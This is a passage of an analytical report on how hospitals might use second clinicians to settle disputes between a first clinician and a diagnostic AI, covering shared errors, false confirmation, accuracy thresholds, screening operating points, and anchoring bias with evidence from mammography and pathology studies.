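A second clinician who never made a mistake would settle all 220 disputes correctly and bring the total number of correct cases to 985, but would never see the other 15.

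Now suppose that the clinician and the AI are exactly as accurate as before, but make the same mistake in 60 cases.

| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 810 |
| Only the clinician right | 85 | 40 |
| Only the AI right | 135 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 60 |
| Disputed cases | 220 | 130 |
| Most that a perfect second clinician can get right | 985 | 940 |

There are 90 fewer disputes and four times as many unnoticed errors. Two disputes arise when the clinician and the AI make mistakes in two different cases, but none arises when they make the same mistake in one case. Each additional shared error therefore removes two disputes and lowers the ceiling by one.

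If a hospital's disputes fell from 220 to 130, it couldn't tell from that drop alone whether the AI had become more accurate or had started making more of the same errors as the clinicians. Better accuracy can reduce disputes. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95% and errors stayed independent, disputes would fall to 185 and only seven or eight errors would go unnoticed.

### How often clinicians and AI make the same mistake

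Clinicians' errors are rarely independent of the AI's. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) breaks down 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinician and the AI were both right in 853 cases and both wrong in 150. Only the AI was right in 359, and only the clinician in 146. They disagreed in about a third of cases. If only those cases had gone to a second clinician who was always right, about a tenth of all the diagnoses would still have been wrong.

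If the errors had been independent, the clinician and the AI would both have been wrong only about 100 times. Wies and colleagues describe the clinicians' and the AI's correctness as independent, because the clinicians made their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. This kept the AI from influencing them, but the same lesions could still be hard for both, and the 50 extra shared errors suggest that some were.

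*The hybrid confirmation tree* reports the same pattern in six datasets on skin cancer, fake videos, forecasting and criminal rearrest. In all six, humans and AI agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain. A hybrid confirmation tree works much like the rule of disagreement, except that the second human makes the final decision in a disputed case. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to ten datasets, four of them medical. On average, a third of cases went to the second human, with a range from about a fifth to about a half, and nobody checked the rest.

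A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a clinician and an AI who are both wrong must agree. Even with dozens of possible diagnoses, they often make the same mistake, and no dispute arises. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI proposed diagnoses in the background while doctors who couldn't see them made their own. The AI was wrong in 47 of these consultations, and in 19 of them (40%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. When other doctors could see the AI's suggestions, they made the same mistake as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much seeing the suggestion mattered.

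*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* provides better evidence of the AI's influence. Pathologists working with AI missed the diagnosis in 35 of 920 reviews, and in 19 of those the AI was wrong too. All 19 involved the same six difficult cases, some with damaged images or tissue cut at an awkward angle. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when they reviewed the slides without AI. This supports Kempt and colleagues' worry that clinicians who see the AI's answer first will adopt it. Some pathologists here seem to have accepted wrong answers that they would otherwise have disputed.

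### False confirmation

*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues) treats false confirmation as the main danger in Kempt and Nagel's rule. The paper uses the term for any case in which the AI agrees with a clinician's wrong diagnosis, whether or not the clinician becomes more confident. A doctor who is wrong but uneasy might otherwise order another test or ask a colleague, but may see no need to once the AI agrees.

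Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, reports an experiment in which 11 physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. The AI was designed to be wrong 40% of the time. In 22% of the diagnoses, the physician and the AI were both wrong, and the physicians accepted the AI's agreement every time. One physician said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning". Adding the explanation led a physician to question the diagnosis in only one of 48 cases.

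This shows that the AI's agreement didn't prompt physicians to reconsider their diagnoses. Physicians who received no AI answer would presumably have kept theirs too, so this isn't evidence that the agreement did harm. Rosenbacke acknowledges that these errors could have happened without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues come closer to testing the effect on confidence. Their 28 pathology experts estimated tumour cells in 20 images on their own, and again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate. When the AI's estimate was close to a participant's own earlier one, participants ended up closer to the AI's estimate and more confident, even if their earlier estimate was poor. The closeness is weak evidence of the AI's influence, since someone who ignored the AI and repeated their first estimate would also end up close to it. That doesn't explain the rise in confidence as easily. Time pressure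 made participants rely more on the AI in general, but it seemed to weaken the effect of a matching answer. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners assessing skin lesions, wrong AI advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points while confidence rose by 5.7 points. That study doesn't separate doctors who had already made the same mistake as the AI from doctors who made it because of the AI's advice.

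Clinicians sometimes change a diagnosis that the AI supports. In the 150 melanoma cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong, clinicians switched to the right answer in 19 after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. But they also switched away from the right answer in 58 of the 853 cases in which both were right. Simply urging clinicians to doubt their diagnosis when the AI agrees could therefore do more harm than good.

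Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate how common false confirmation is by multiplying the clinician's error rate by the AI's. If both are right half the time, it occurs in a quarter of cases. If the AI's accuracy instead exceeds 95%, it occurs in less than 3%. This calculation assumes that the clinician and the AI make errors independently. For the melanoma data, it gives 100 shared errors, but there were actually 150. A low percentage of all cases can also be misleading when few patients have the disease, as in breast screening.

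### The operating point sets the number of disputes

In Norwegian double reading, any mammogram that either radiologist finds suspicious goes to a consensus meeting of at least two radiologists. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues ran an AI system on 122,969 past examinations and simulated replacing one of the radiologists with it (*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, 2022).

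The two radiologists sent 8.8% of examinations to consensus. If the AI had been set to flag 5.8% of examinations, the average rate for an individual radiologist, 10.4% would have gone to consensus. If it had been set to flag about 10%, 14.2% would have gone. The radiologist and the AI both flagged a few of these examinations, but they disagreed on most.

Double reading had found 752 cancers. The remaining radiologist and the AI both missed 31 of them at the stricter setting and 23 at the looser one. The looser setting would therefore have flagged eight more of these cancers, and it would have sent 4,670 more examinations to consensus. It would also have flagged 23 more women who later developed interval cancers, though nobody knows how many of those cancers the consensus meeting would have recognised.

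The 31 cancers are shared errors, and Larsen and colleagues could count them only because the radiologist whom the simulation removed had flagged them at the time. If the AI had really replaced that radiologist, the women would have received normal results. These cases make up 0.025% of all examinations but 4% of the cancers that double reading found, so a screening programme should measure shared errors as a proportion of women with cancer.

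The operating point also affects the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. An AI that flags every case disputes every case that the first clinician clears, so a patient is cleared only if both clinicians agree. This leads to few missed cancers and many false alarms. An AI that flags nothing disputes every case that the first clinician flags, so a patient is recalled only if both clinicians agree. This leads to few false alarms and more missed cancers. Neither AI provides any information about the patient, but each changes the outcome through the cases it sends to the second clinician. Berger and colleagues point out that real operating points lie between these extremes, which lets a hospital choose the balance it wants.

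### A second reader for disputed cases only

More disputes mean more work for arbitrators. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) describes a simulation of one way to reduce that work. If the AI agrees with the first reader, it counts as the second reader and the decision stands. If it disagrees, a second human reads the mammogram and the usual procedure follows, with arbitration if necessary.

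The researchers tested this on 280,594 past cases from seven sites in two countries. The AI and the first reader disagreed in 35,199 of them, or 13%. If the AI had been an ordinary second reader, all of these would have gone to arbitration. With a second human reading them first, only 5,056 did, or 2% of all cases. The 87% of cases in which the AI and the first reader agreed needed no second human reading, and screening performance was no worse than with two human readers, within the margin the researchers allowed.

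However, the simulation relied on opinions that the second readers had recorded during ordinary double reading, when they had no AI result and most of the mammograms were straightforward. In the new arrangement they would read only disputed cases. They might become more careful, or they might get used to the AI's false alarms and start dismissing them. The researchers call for studies of this.

Simulations also depend on a guess about how arbitration would end. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) simulated AI as an ordinary second reader in 275,900 cases, and the share sent to arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. If both human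 readers had cleared a woman and the AI flagged her, the simulation therefore always overruled the AI. It couldn't show whether an arbitrator who looked where the AI pointed would have found a cancer that both readers had missed. Larsen and colleagues give a range instead. With the AI at the stricter setting, they estimate that screening would find 5.9 to 6.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, depending on how many of the later interval cancers the consensus meeting would have caught.

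### Sending cases on in one direction only

The rule of disagreement applies whether the AI or the clinician is the one who suspects disease. A hospital could instead use a one-way trigger and ask a second clinician only when the AI suspects disease and the first clinician doesn't. Only 36 of the 113 disputes between cardiologists and EchoGo Pro were of this kind, so a one-way trigger would have spared second clinicians about two thirds of the cases.

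If a case goes to a second clinician only when the AI suspects disease and the first clinician doesn't, the second clinician can catch a disease that the first one missed but never reviews the first one's false alarms. That suits a condition for which a missed diagnosis is much worse than an unnecessary test. Sending on only the cases where the first clinician suspects disease and the AI doesn't could spare patients unnecessary procedures. But if the second clinician wrongly sided with the AI, a patient with the disease could go untreated.

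A hospital can also use the AI's score to call in a second clinician without waiting for a dispute. Larsen and colleagues simulated several such arrangements, using scores from 1 to 10. In one, a single radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 5, and two radiologists read the rest. This detected 747 of the 752 cancers and reduced the number of readings by a quarter. When nobody read the mammograms that scored 1 to 5 and two radiologists still read the rest, 735 cancers were detected and the readings were halved. Replacing one radiologist with the AI also halved the readings, but detected only 721 or 729 cancers, depending on the AI's threshold. The differences between the arrangements that halved the readings were not statistically significant. Still, two radiologists reading every high-scoring mammogram can catch an error that one radiologist and an AI with a strict threshold would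 both make. But if nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms, no clinician can disagree when the AI wrongly gives a low score.

### Checking cases in which everyone agrees

A hospital could send a random sample of agreed cases to a second clinician, rather than all of them, as Jongsma and Sand's argument would require. In the example with 60 shared errors, a tenth of the 870 agreed cases is 87, of which about six are wrong. If errors were independent, a tenth of the agreed cases would be 78, with one or two wrong.

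Reviewing a tenth of the cases corrects at most about a tenth of the errors that the clinician and the AI share, so it does little for patients directly, but it helps the hospital estimate how many such errors there are. A hospital that found six where it expected one or two would have good reason to stop treating the AI's agreement as confirmation. The reviewers can also be wrong, so the hospital would need to check their verdicts against further tests or what later happened to the patients.

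In screening, random review would take far too many readings. At the stricter setting in the Norwegian simulation, the 31 cancers were among about 110,000 examinations that neither the radiologist nor the AI had flagged. A reviewer would have to read about 11,000 of those examinations to come across three of the cancers. Counting interval cancers is more practical, but it takes years, and some of those cancers were not visible at the time of screening.

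Hospitals could find more errors per reading by reviewing the cases in which the AI is least certain. The six difficult cases in the pathology study all had low confidence scores. Rosenbacke suggests letting the AI answer "uncertain" as well as positive or negative, and a hospital could consult a second clinician whenever it gives that answer, even though the answer doesn't contradict the first clinician. This wouldn't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, so a hospital would still need to review a random sample of cases in which the clinician and the AI agree.

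## How good the second clinician has to be

A second clinician will get some disputed cases wrong. Whether a second opinion is worth getting depends on how accurate the clinician is on such cases and on what the hospital would do without one.

In the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the first clinician is right 85% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right in 765 cases, and they disagree in 220. If the second clinician settles every dispute and is right in a share *a* of them, the total number of correct answers is 765 + 220*a*. The second clinician's accuracy on the other 780 cases doesn't affect this total, because nobody asks them about those.

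Without asking a second clinician, the hospital could always side with the first, who is right in 85 of the 220 disputes, for a total of 850. Or it could always side with the AI, which is right in 135, for a total of 900. So the second clinician has to be right in more than 85 disputes (38.6%) to beat ignoring the AI, and in more than 135 (61.4%) to beat following it.

If the second clinician is right in 85% of disputes, the total is 952. At 60% it is 897, which is much better than the first clinician alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. Even settling disputes by tossing a coin would give 875. A study that compares second opinions only with an unaided clinician could therefore find a benefit when the second clinician has no skill. Such a study should also report how well the AI does alone.

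In a yes-or-no dispute exactly one side is right, so the two thresholds add up to 100% and the higher one is at least 50%. Let *h* be the first clinician's accuracy, *m* the AI's accuracy and *d* the share of cases they dispute. The threshold for beating the AI is its share of correct answers in disputes, ½ + (*m* − *h*)/(2*d*), which here is 0.5 + 0.05/0.44, or 61.4%. The formula holds whether or not the errors are independent. With the 60 shared errors of the earlier example, there are only 130 disputes and the threshold rises to 69.2%.

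The threshold also rises quickly as the AI improves. The table keeps the first clinician at 85% and the errors independent.

| AI's accuracy | Disputes per 1,000 cases | Accuracy on disputes needed to beat ignoring the AI | Accuracy on disputes needed to beat following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 290 | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 85% | 255 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 220 | 38.6% | 61.4% |
| 95% | 185 | 23.0% | 77.0% |
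| 99% | 157 | 5.4% | 94.6% |

When the AI is very accurate, consulting almost any second clinician leads to fewer errors than relying on the first clinician alone, but hardly any second clinician would reduce errors below the AI's own rate. Kempt and Nagel could still want a second opinion for the sake of reasons and responsibility, but patients would then be exposed to some extra errors.

Real disputes can fall on either side of these thresholds. In the melanoma data from Wies and colleagues, the AI was right in 71.1% of the 505 disputes, while the clinicians were right in 66.2% of all their diagnoses. A second clinician who was right in 66.2% of the disputes would have brought the total to about 1,187 correct diagnoses out of 1,508, compared with 1,212 from following the AI. In the study of children with brittle bones, the radiologists were right in 88% of disputes, so a second clinician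 would have had to be right in more than 88% of them to improve on ignoring the AI.

### Which side the second clinician backs

Suppose the second clinician backs the AI in half of the 135 disputes where it is right, and backs the first clinician in 95% of the 85 disputes where that clinician is right. The second clinician then settles about 148 disputes correctly, bringing the total number of correct decisions to about 913. That is 13 more than the AI alone gets right, although half of the first clinician's errors in these disputes go uncorrected.

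Compared with always following the AI, asking the second clinician corrects about 81 cases that the AI gets wrong but introduces errors in about 68 that it gets right. Compared with ignoring the AI, it corrects a different 68 or so errors, made by the first clinician, and introduces only four. A cautious colleague who seldom believes the AI can easily do better than ignoring it but worse than following it. If this second clinician backed the AI in only a third of the disputed cases where it was right, the total would be about 891 correct answers.

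A colleague might also side with the first clinician out of loyalty or distrust of software. If they do so in 95% of disputes, regardless of who is right, the total rises only from 850 to about 853. Anyone whose choice is unrelated to who is right will average between 850 and 900. To beat the AI, the second clinician must tell its good answers from its bad ones well enough to make up for the good answers they reject.

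### Why disputed cases are harder

Disputed cases tend to be harder than average, because clear-cut cases rarely cause disputes. A hospital therefore can't assume that a clinician will be as accurate on them as usual.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norwegian breast screening whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. Among recalls made after a consensus meeting, 2,327 of 10,970 (21%) led to a cancer diagnosis when both radiologists had found something suspicious, compared with 697 of 8,810 (8%) when only one had. The cancers that only one radiologist had flagged were also smaller, with a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those that both had flagged.

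Dismissing disputed mammograms also carried risk. Of the women whose disputed mammograms were dismissed at the meetings, 97 out of 27,008 developed interval cancers. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high among all women dismissed at the meetings as among women whom both radiologists had cleared. Some of these cancers may not have been visible at the time, but disagreement between the radiologists was still a sign of higher risk.

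Disputes with an AI may vary more in difficulty than disputes between clinicians. If software mistakes a skin fold for a nodule, almost any radiologist can reject the warning at a glance. If the first clinician was tired and overlooked an obvious fracture, a colleague will probably see it. Both cases are easier to settle than a dispute over a faint shadow about which good radiologists differ. A hospital therefore has to measure how often its second clinicians are right in disputes with its own AI, rather than use a figure from disputes between humans.

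### Shared blind spots

The second clinician may also make the same mistakes as the first. Both may have trained at the same hospital, learned the same rules of thumb and seen few cases of the same rare disease.

Suppose the second clinician is right in 85% of all cases, but in only 60% of the cases the first clinician gets wrong. To average 85%, they must be right in about 89% of the cases the first clinician gets right. If the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, they will correctly settle 81 of the 135 disputes where the AI is right and 76 of the 85 where the first clinician is right. This brings the total number of correct decisions to 922, which is 30 fewer than if the second clinician's errors were independent of the first's. At the same overall accuracy, having the second clinician settle disputes is better than following the AI alone only if they are right in more than about 42% of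 the cases the first clinician gets wrong.

A second clinician's independence can therefore matter more than their accuracy. On the same assumption, the clinician who brought the total to 913 would be right in about 88% of all cases. A slightly less accurate but fully independent colleague would bring the total to 952.

*Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) gives figures from three screening programmes that can be used to estimate how independent radiologists' misses are. In Norway, individual radiologists flagged 70.2% of cancers on average, and at least one of a pair flagged 81.6%. If their misses had been independent, a pair would have flagged about 91%. Instead, the second radiologist flagged only about 38% of the cancers that the first one missed. The same calculation gives about 22% in England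 and 20% in Sweden.

These rough estimates probably understate how well the radiologists did. The missed cancers include interval cancers, and no reader could have flagged those that weren't yet visible. Some second readers may also have seen the first reader's verdict, which could have influenced theirs. Still, the gap is wide enough to rule out treating a second radiologist's reading as independent of the first, with the same chance of success.

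Shared mistakes were worse among pathologists examining moles and melanomas. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) had 187 pathologists each classify 48 skin biopsies into five categories of severity, and compared their answers with the consensus of three experienced pathologists. They then simulated second opinions by combining answers from different pathologists. If two disagreed, a third broke the tie, and if all three differed, the middle category became the diagnosis.

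Single pathologists were wrong in 47.9% of cases by this standard, and second opinions on every case reduced that only to 44.8%. The improvement came entirely from overdiagnosis, which fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, while underdiagnosis went from 41.6% to 41.7%. If most pathologists underestimate a lesion's severity, another one will usually make the same mistake.

Seeking second opinions only on certain diagnoses can even be harmful. When Piepkorn and colleagues simulated second opinions only for biopsies the first pathologist had put in the most severe category, the share of the most severe melanomas that ended up underdiagnosed rose from 27.9% to 33.6%. This happened because a second opinion could only lower those diagnoses, and nobody reviewed the severe melanomas the first pathologist had underrated. A hospital that used one-way triggers for second opinions with an AI would run the same risk.

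### Unequal harms and more than two answers

If we judge a second clinician only by how often they are right, a missed cancer counts no more than an unnecessary recall. In the screening example at the start of this report, the reader and the AI disagreed about 100 women, one of whom had cancer. A second clinician who cleared all 100 would be right 99% of the time but would miss the only cancer.

It is better to count missed cancers and unnecessary recalls separately. Suppose that, in disputes like these, the second clinician recalls 80% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. For every 100 disputes, they find 0.8 cancers and recall 9.9 healthy women. Asking them is better than ignoring the AI only if missing a cancer is more than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Following the AI would mean recalling all 100 women. Asking the second clinician instead spares 89 healthy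 women a recall but misses 0.2 cancers, which is better unless missing a cancer is more than about 445 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

Asking a second clinician who is 90% accurate can be worse than ignoring the AI if recalls are harmful enough. In the Norwegian data, disputes between radiologists led to about 12 recalls without cancer for each cancer found, compared with fewer than four when both radiologists suspected cancer. A programme that accepts the first ratio has in effect decided that finding one cancer justifies about 12 recalls without cancer. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology*, an analysis of second opinions on breast biopsies in the United States, also separates overdiagnosis from underdiagnosis, and it adds the cost of care over the following year.

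When there are more than two possible answers, the first clinician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 110 of 220 disputes, the first clinician in 60 and neither in 50. The second clinician must then be right in more than 50% of disputes to beat the AI and more than 27.3% to beat the first clinician. The thresholds no longer add up to 100%. A second clinician who can only choose between their two answers can be right in at most 170 disputes.

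Letting the second clinician propose something else removes that limit, but can leave the hospital with three different answers. Piepkorn and colleagues could take the middle answer because their categories ran from mild to severe. There is no middle diagnosis among pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung, so someone has to choose one or order another test.

### Second opinions without AI

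*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) is the largest study in this report of what a second human reader adds, covering 805,206 women at 33 English breast-screening centres. The first reader wanted to recall 38,295 women (4.76%). Including the women whom only the second reader wanted to recall raised the total to 49,857 (6.19%), and arbitration then cut it to 32,863 (4.08%). The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged.

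The arrangement therefore found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, and recalled fewer women. The second reader found the extra cancers, and arbitration removed more recalls than the second reader had added. The arbitrators' job was not easy, because the second reader had added 11,562 women to the list and only about one in 18 of them turned out to have one of those 627 cancers.

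The difference may overstate the value of an independent opinion. AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* notes that the readers knew whether they were reading first or second. A first reader who expects a colleague to check the mammogram may behave differently from one working alone. Only 12 of the 33 centres hid the first reader's decision from the second. The cancers that only the second reader flagged were also smaller, lower in grade and more often confined to the milk ducts. Some might never have harmed the woman, so the health benefit may be smaller than the number of cancers suggests.

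*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports Dutch results from acting on every objection, without arbitration to reduce recalls. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 of 99,013 women and found 616 cancers. A second radiologist, who didn't know the first one's decisions, added 612 recalls, which led to 82 more cancer diagnoses and 530 more false alarms. About 13% of the added recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first radiologist's.

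Screening studies can check readers' verdicts against later diagnoses, but many other studies of second opinions only count how often the diagnosis changed. The best known of these, *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), covers 286 patients referred from primary care to the Mayo Clinic. It compares their referral diagnoses with their final diagnoses. The two were the same in 36 cases. In 188, the final diagnosis was a more precise version of the original, and in 62 it was distinctly different.

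In its announcement, Mayo Clinic treated consistency between the two diagnoses as a measure of diagnostic error, and the lead researcher, James Naessens, called it troubling that more than one in five of these patients might have been completely misdiagnosed. The final diagnoses may well have been better, since specialists at a large centre could draw on more expertise and later information, but the comparison can't show this because the first ones were judged against them. If Mayo's doctors had replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the change would have counted as an error by the referring clinician.

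Second opinions can change many diagnoses without improving accuracy. Suppose two doctors answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 18% of cases. If the second doctor's answer always replaces the first's, half of those changes will correct an error and half will introduce one, so accuracy will stay at 90%.

The patients in the Mayo study were also unusual. Primary-care clinicians often refer people because they don't know what is wrong, so it is normal for a specialist to sharpen a vague first diagnosis. The sample included every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant and an equal number of randomly chosen patients referred by physicians. Both the 21% and the much-quoted 88% who received a new or refined diagnosis are weak evidence of how often a second clinician would be right in a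 dispute with an AI.

### Choosing the second clinician

The easiest second clinician to ask is whichever colleague is free. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, tested how much better a hospital could do by choosing more selectively. They took 115 American pathologists' diagnoses of 240 breast biopsies and simulated second and third opinions the same way as the skin study. Difficult cases were far more common among these biopsies than in pathologists' normal work.

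Pathologists working alone disagreed with the expert consensus in 24.7% of cases. With second opinions from randomly chosen colleagues on every case, the rate fell to 18.1%. Pathologists who interpreted at least ten breast biopsies a week disagreed in 21.5% of cases when working alone, and in 14.3% when all the opinions came from this group. The biggest improvement came when pathologists who saw fewer biopsies got second opinions from ones who saw more. But adding second opinions from random colleagues still gave better results than one high-volume pathologist working alone, so second opinions can still help a hospital with few specialists.

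The choice of cases also mattered. Most American laboratories with a policy require a second opinion when the first pathologist considers a case invasive cancer, but getting second opinions only on those cases made no significant difference, since pathologists already agree about most of them. Getting one whenever the first pathologist wanted it or laboratory policy required it reduced the error rate to 19.2%, almost as low as getting one every time. Even with the best choice of colleague, errors remained common for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Single pathologists were wrong in 52.2% of atypia cases, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy.

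Specialist training seems to be a better guide to accuracy than seniority. In the skin study, the general pathologists were on average seven years older than those with specialist training in skin pathology, and 42% of them had at least 20 years' experience with such lesions, compared with 12% of the specialists. Yet on a single reading the general pathologists misclassified 66.2% of thin invasive melanomas, while the specialists misclassified 43.5%. Errors were lowest when specialists gave every opinion.

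Part of this advantage could come from how the two pathology studies define errors. Both count an answer as wrong when it differs from the consensus of three experts, and specialists may agree with those experts partly because they learned the same conventions. Elmore and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that patients' later outcomes are not a clean test either, because treatment changes the course of the disease. That is fair, but the studies still measure agreement with leading specialists more directly than benefit to patients.

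A hospital might prefer a panel to a single second clinician, but a panel helps much less when its members find the same disputes hard. If three clinicians are each right in 70% of disputes and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 78.4%, which in the running example means about 937 correct cases rather than 919. Now suppose that 70% is an average over two equal groups of disputes, easy ones in which each clinician is right 95% of the time and hard ones in which each is right 45%. The majority is then right in 99.3% of the easy disputes and only 42.5% of the hard ones, or 70.9% overall. The panel gets about 921 cases right, two more than a single clinician, with three times the work. Voting reinforces the view most clinicians already hold, which is also why it did so little for the underdiagnosed melanomas. A panel that discusses cases might do better, if the one member who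 sees the problem can persuade the others.

Pairing clinicians by past performance has shown little benefit so far. Gommers and colleagues modelled radiologists in Sweden, England and Norway and simulated pairs with similar or opposite rates of detection and false alarms. No arrangement found significantly more cancers than random pairing, but pairing radiologists with similar false-alarm rates reduced false alarms by 3% to 5%. The model may be too simple to find a good match. It gives each radiologist one level of sensitivity and each cancer one level of difficulty, so it can't represent a pair in which one radiologist is good at spotting tiny calcium deposits and the other at spotting distorted tissue. Such pairs would be the most likely to catch cancers that one member misses.

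In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) try to predict which expert will disagree with the AI about a particular case. In the simpler of their two methods, they train a separate model on each expert's past judgements. They then choose the expert whose model gives the lowest probability of a yes when the AI predicts yes, or the highest when it predicts no.

Their other method needs less data about each expert. It uses a single model trained on all the experts' judgements and estimates how the model's answer to the new case would shift if one expert's past judgements counted slightly more. They call this shift the expert's influence and choose the expert who would move the answer furthest from the AI's. If no expert would move it away from the AI's answer, the system can recommend not asking anyone.

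They tested both methods on 98 sets of images from colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix. Six physicians had judged the quality of each set, and they disagreed on about two thirds of the sets. The influence method picked a physician who disagreed with the AI in 72% of those disputed cases, compared with 64% for the separate models. It also spread the requests more evenly, so no single physician would have been overloaded.

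This is a small test of whether the methods can find disagreement, and the physicians were judging images rather than diagnosing disease. A physician who disagrees with the AI isn't necessarily right. In a disputed case, the first clinician already disagrees with the AI, so choosing a second who is likely to disagree with it too would bias the result towards the first clinician. In the running example, a second clinician who always rejected the AI's answer would bring the total back to 850. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that their approach can also find an expert who would argue for the AI's answer, which might be more useful in a disputed case. An expert who is likely to object to the AI's answer would be most useful when the first clinician and the AI agree, because that expert might catch an error they share.

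The most direct approach is to choose clinicians who have settled past disputes correctly. If a clinician has been right in 70 of 100 disputes with known outcomes, their long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. In the running example, a clinician needs to be right in only 61.4% of disputes to do better than the AI, but a hospital still couldn't be sure that this one does. It would need several hundred disputes to tell, and in breast screening it might wait years to learn who was right.

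## What the second clinician is shown, and how it sways them

Even a well-chosen second clinician can go wrong because of what the hospital shows them. When the first radiologist reads a chest X-ray as normal but the AI marks a spot in the left lung, the hospital could give the second radiologist the X-ray alone, or add the first radiologist's report, the AI's mark, or both. Each addition may help them notice something, but it may also cause *anchoring*, in which people's judgement shifts towards an opinion they saw before forming their own. Following a machine's opinion without enough checking is called *automation bias*.

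| What the second clinician sees | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The case alone | An opinion that neither the first clinician nor the AI has influenced | Overlooking the disputed finding, or expecting disease because someone sent the case on |
| The case and the first clinician's opinion | The first clinician's observations, reasons and knowledge of the patient | Anchoring on a colleague |
| The case and the AI's output | A pointer to something the first clinician may have missed | Automation bias, or dismissing a finding because it came from software |
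| Everything | A chance to weigh each side against the other | Anchoring and automation bias together |

Showing the second clinician only the case can leave the dispute unsettled, even though it sounds like the safest option. If a second radiologist reports the X-ray as normal, nobody knows whether they looked at the disputed spot and dismissed it or never noticed it.

It is also hard to hide the earlier answers from the second clinician. If a hospital sends on only disputed cases and the question is yes or no, anyone who sees the first clinician's answer can work out the AI's. With a one-way trigger, the second clinician can work out both answers just from receiving the case. To prevent this, the hospital would have to mix disputed cases with ones on which the first clinician and the AI agreed. In the running example, adding 220 agreed cases to the 220 disputed ones would double the second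 clinician's readings to 440, though the extra readings could also serve as the random check for shared errors.

Mixing in agreed cases would also make the second clinician's workload more like ordinary practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists reread 758 Swedish mammograms, half from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the others. The study radiologists, reading without AI, recalled 81% of the women with cancer but cleared only 67% of the others. They hadn't been told how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised and became quicker to suspect it. A second clinician who sees only disputed cases might shift in the same way.

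### Seeing another doctor's diagnosis

The closest test of anchoring in medical second opinions is a randomised trial by Joann Elmore and colleagues, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In the trial, 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, each classified 18 biopsies without seeing an earlier diagnosis. They used a five-step scale from benign to the more advanced invasive melanomas. According to the University of Washington's biostatistics department, they classified the same 18 again at least a year later, without knowing that they had seen them before.

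For a random subset of the biopsies, participants now saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis. The researchers always chose one that was either more or less severe than the participant's first diagnosis. For the remaining biopsies, they told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available. They needed this comparison because doctors sometimes change their minds about a slide without any outside influence.

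Participants moved towards the diagnosis they saw. After seeing a more severe one, they were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their own as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). After seeing a less severe one, they were 1.38 times as likely to lower it (1.19 to 1.59). In MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, Elmore suggests that more severe diagnoses had the larger effect because doctors worry about missing something. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

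Participants were poor judges of their own susceptibility. Before the trial, 31% said that an earlier diagnosis did not influence them. MDedge reports that these participants were still 1.29 times as likely to raise a diagnosis after seeing a more severe one, compared with 1.64 times for those who said it had some influence. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and they were about equally likely to lower a diagnosis.

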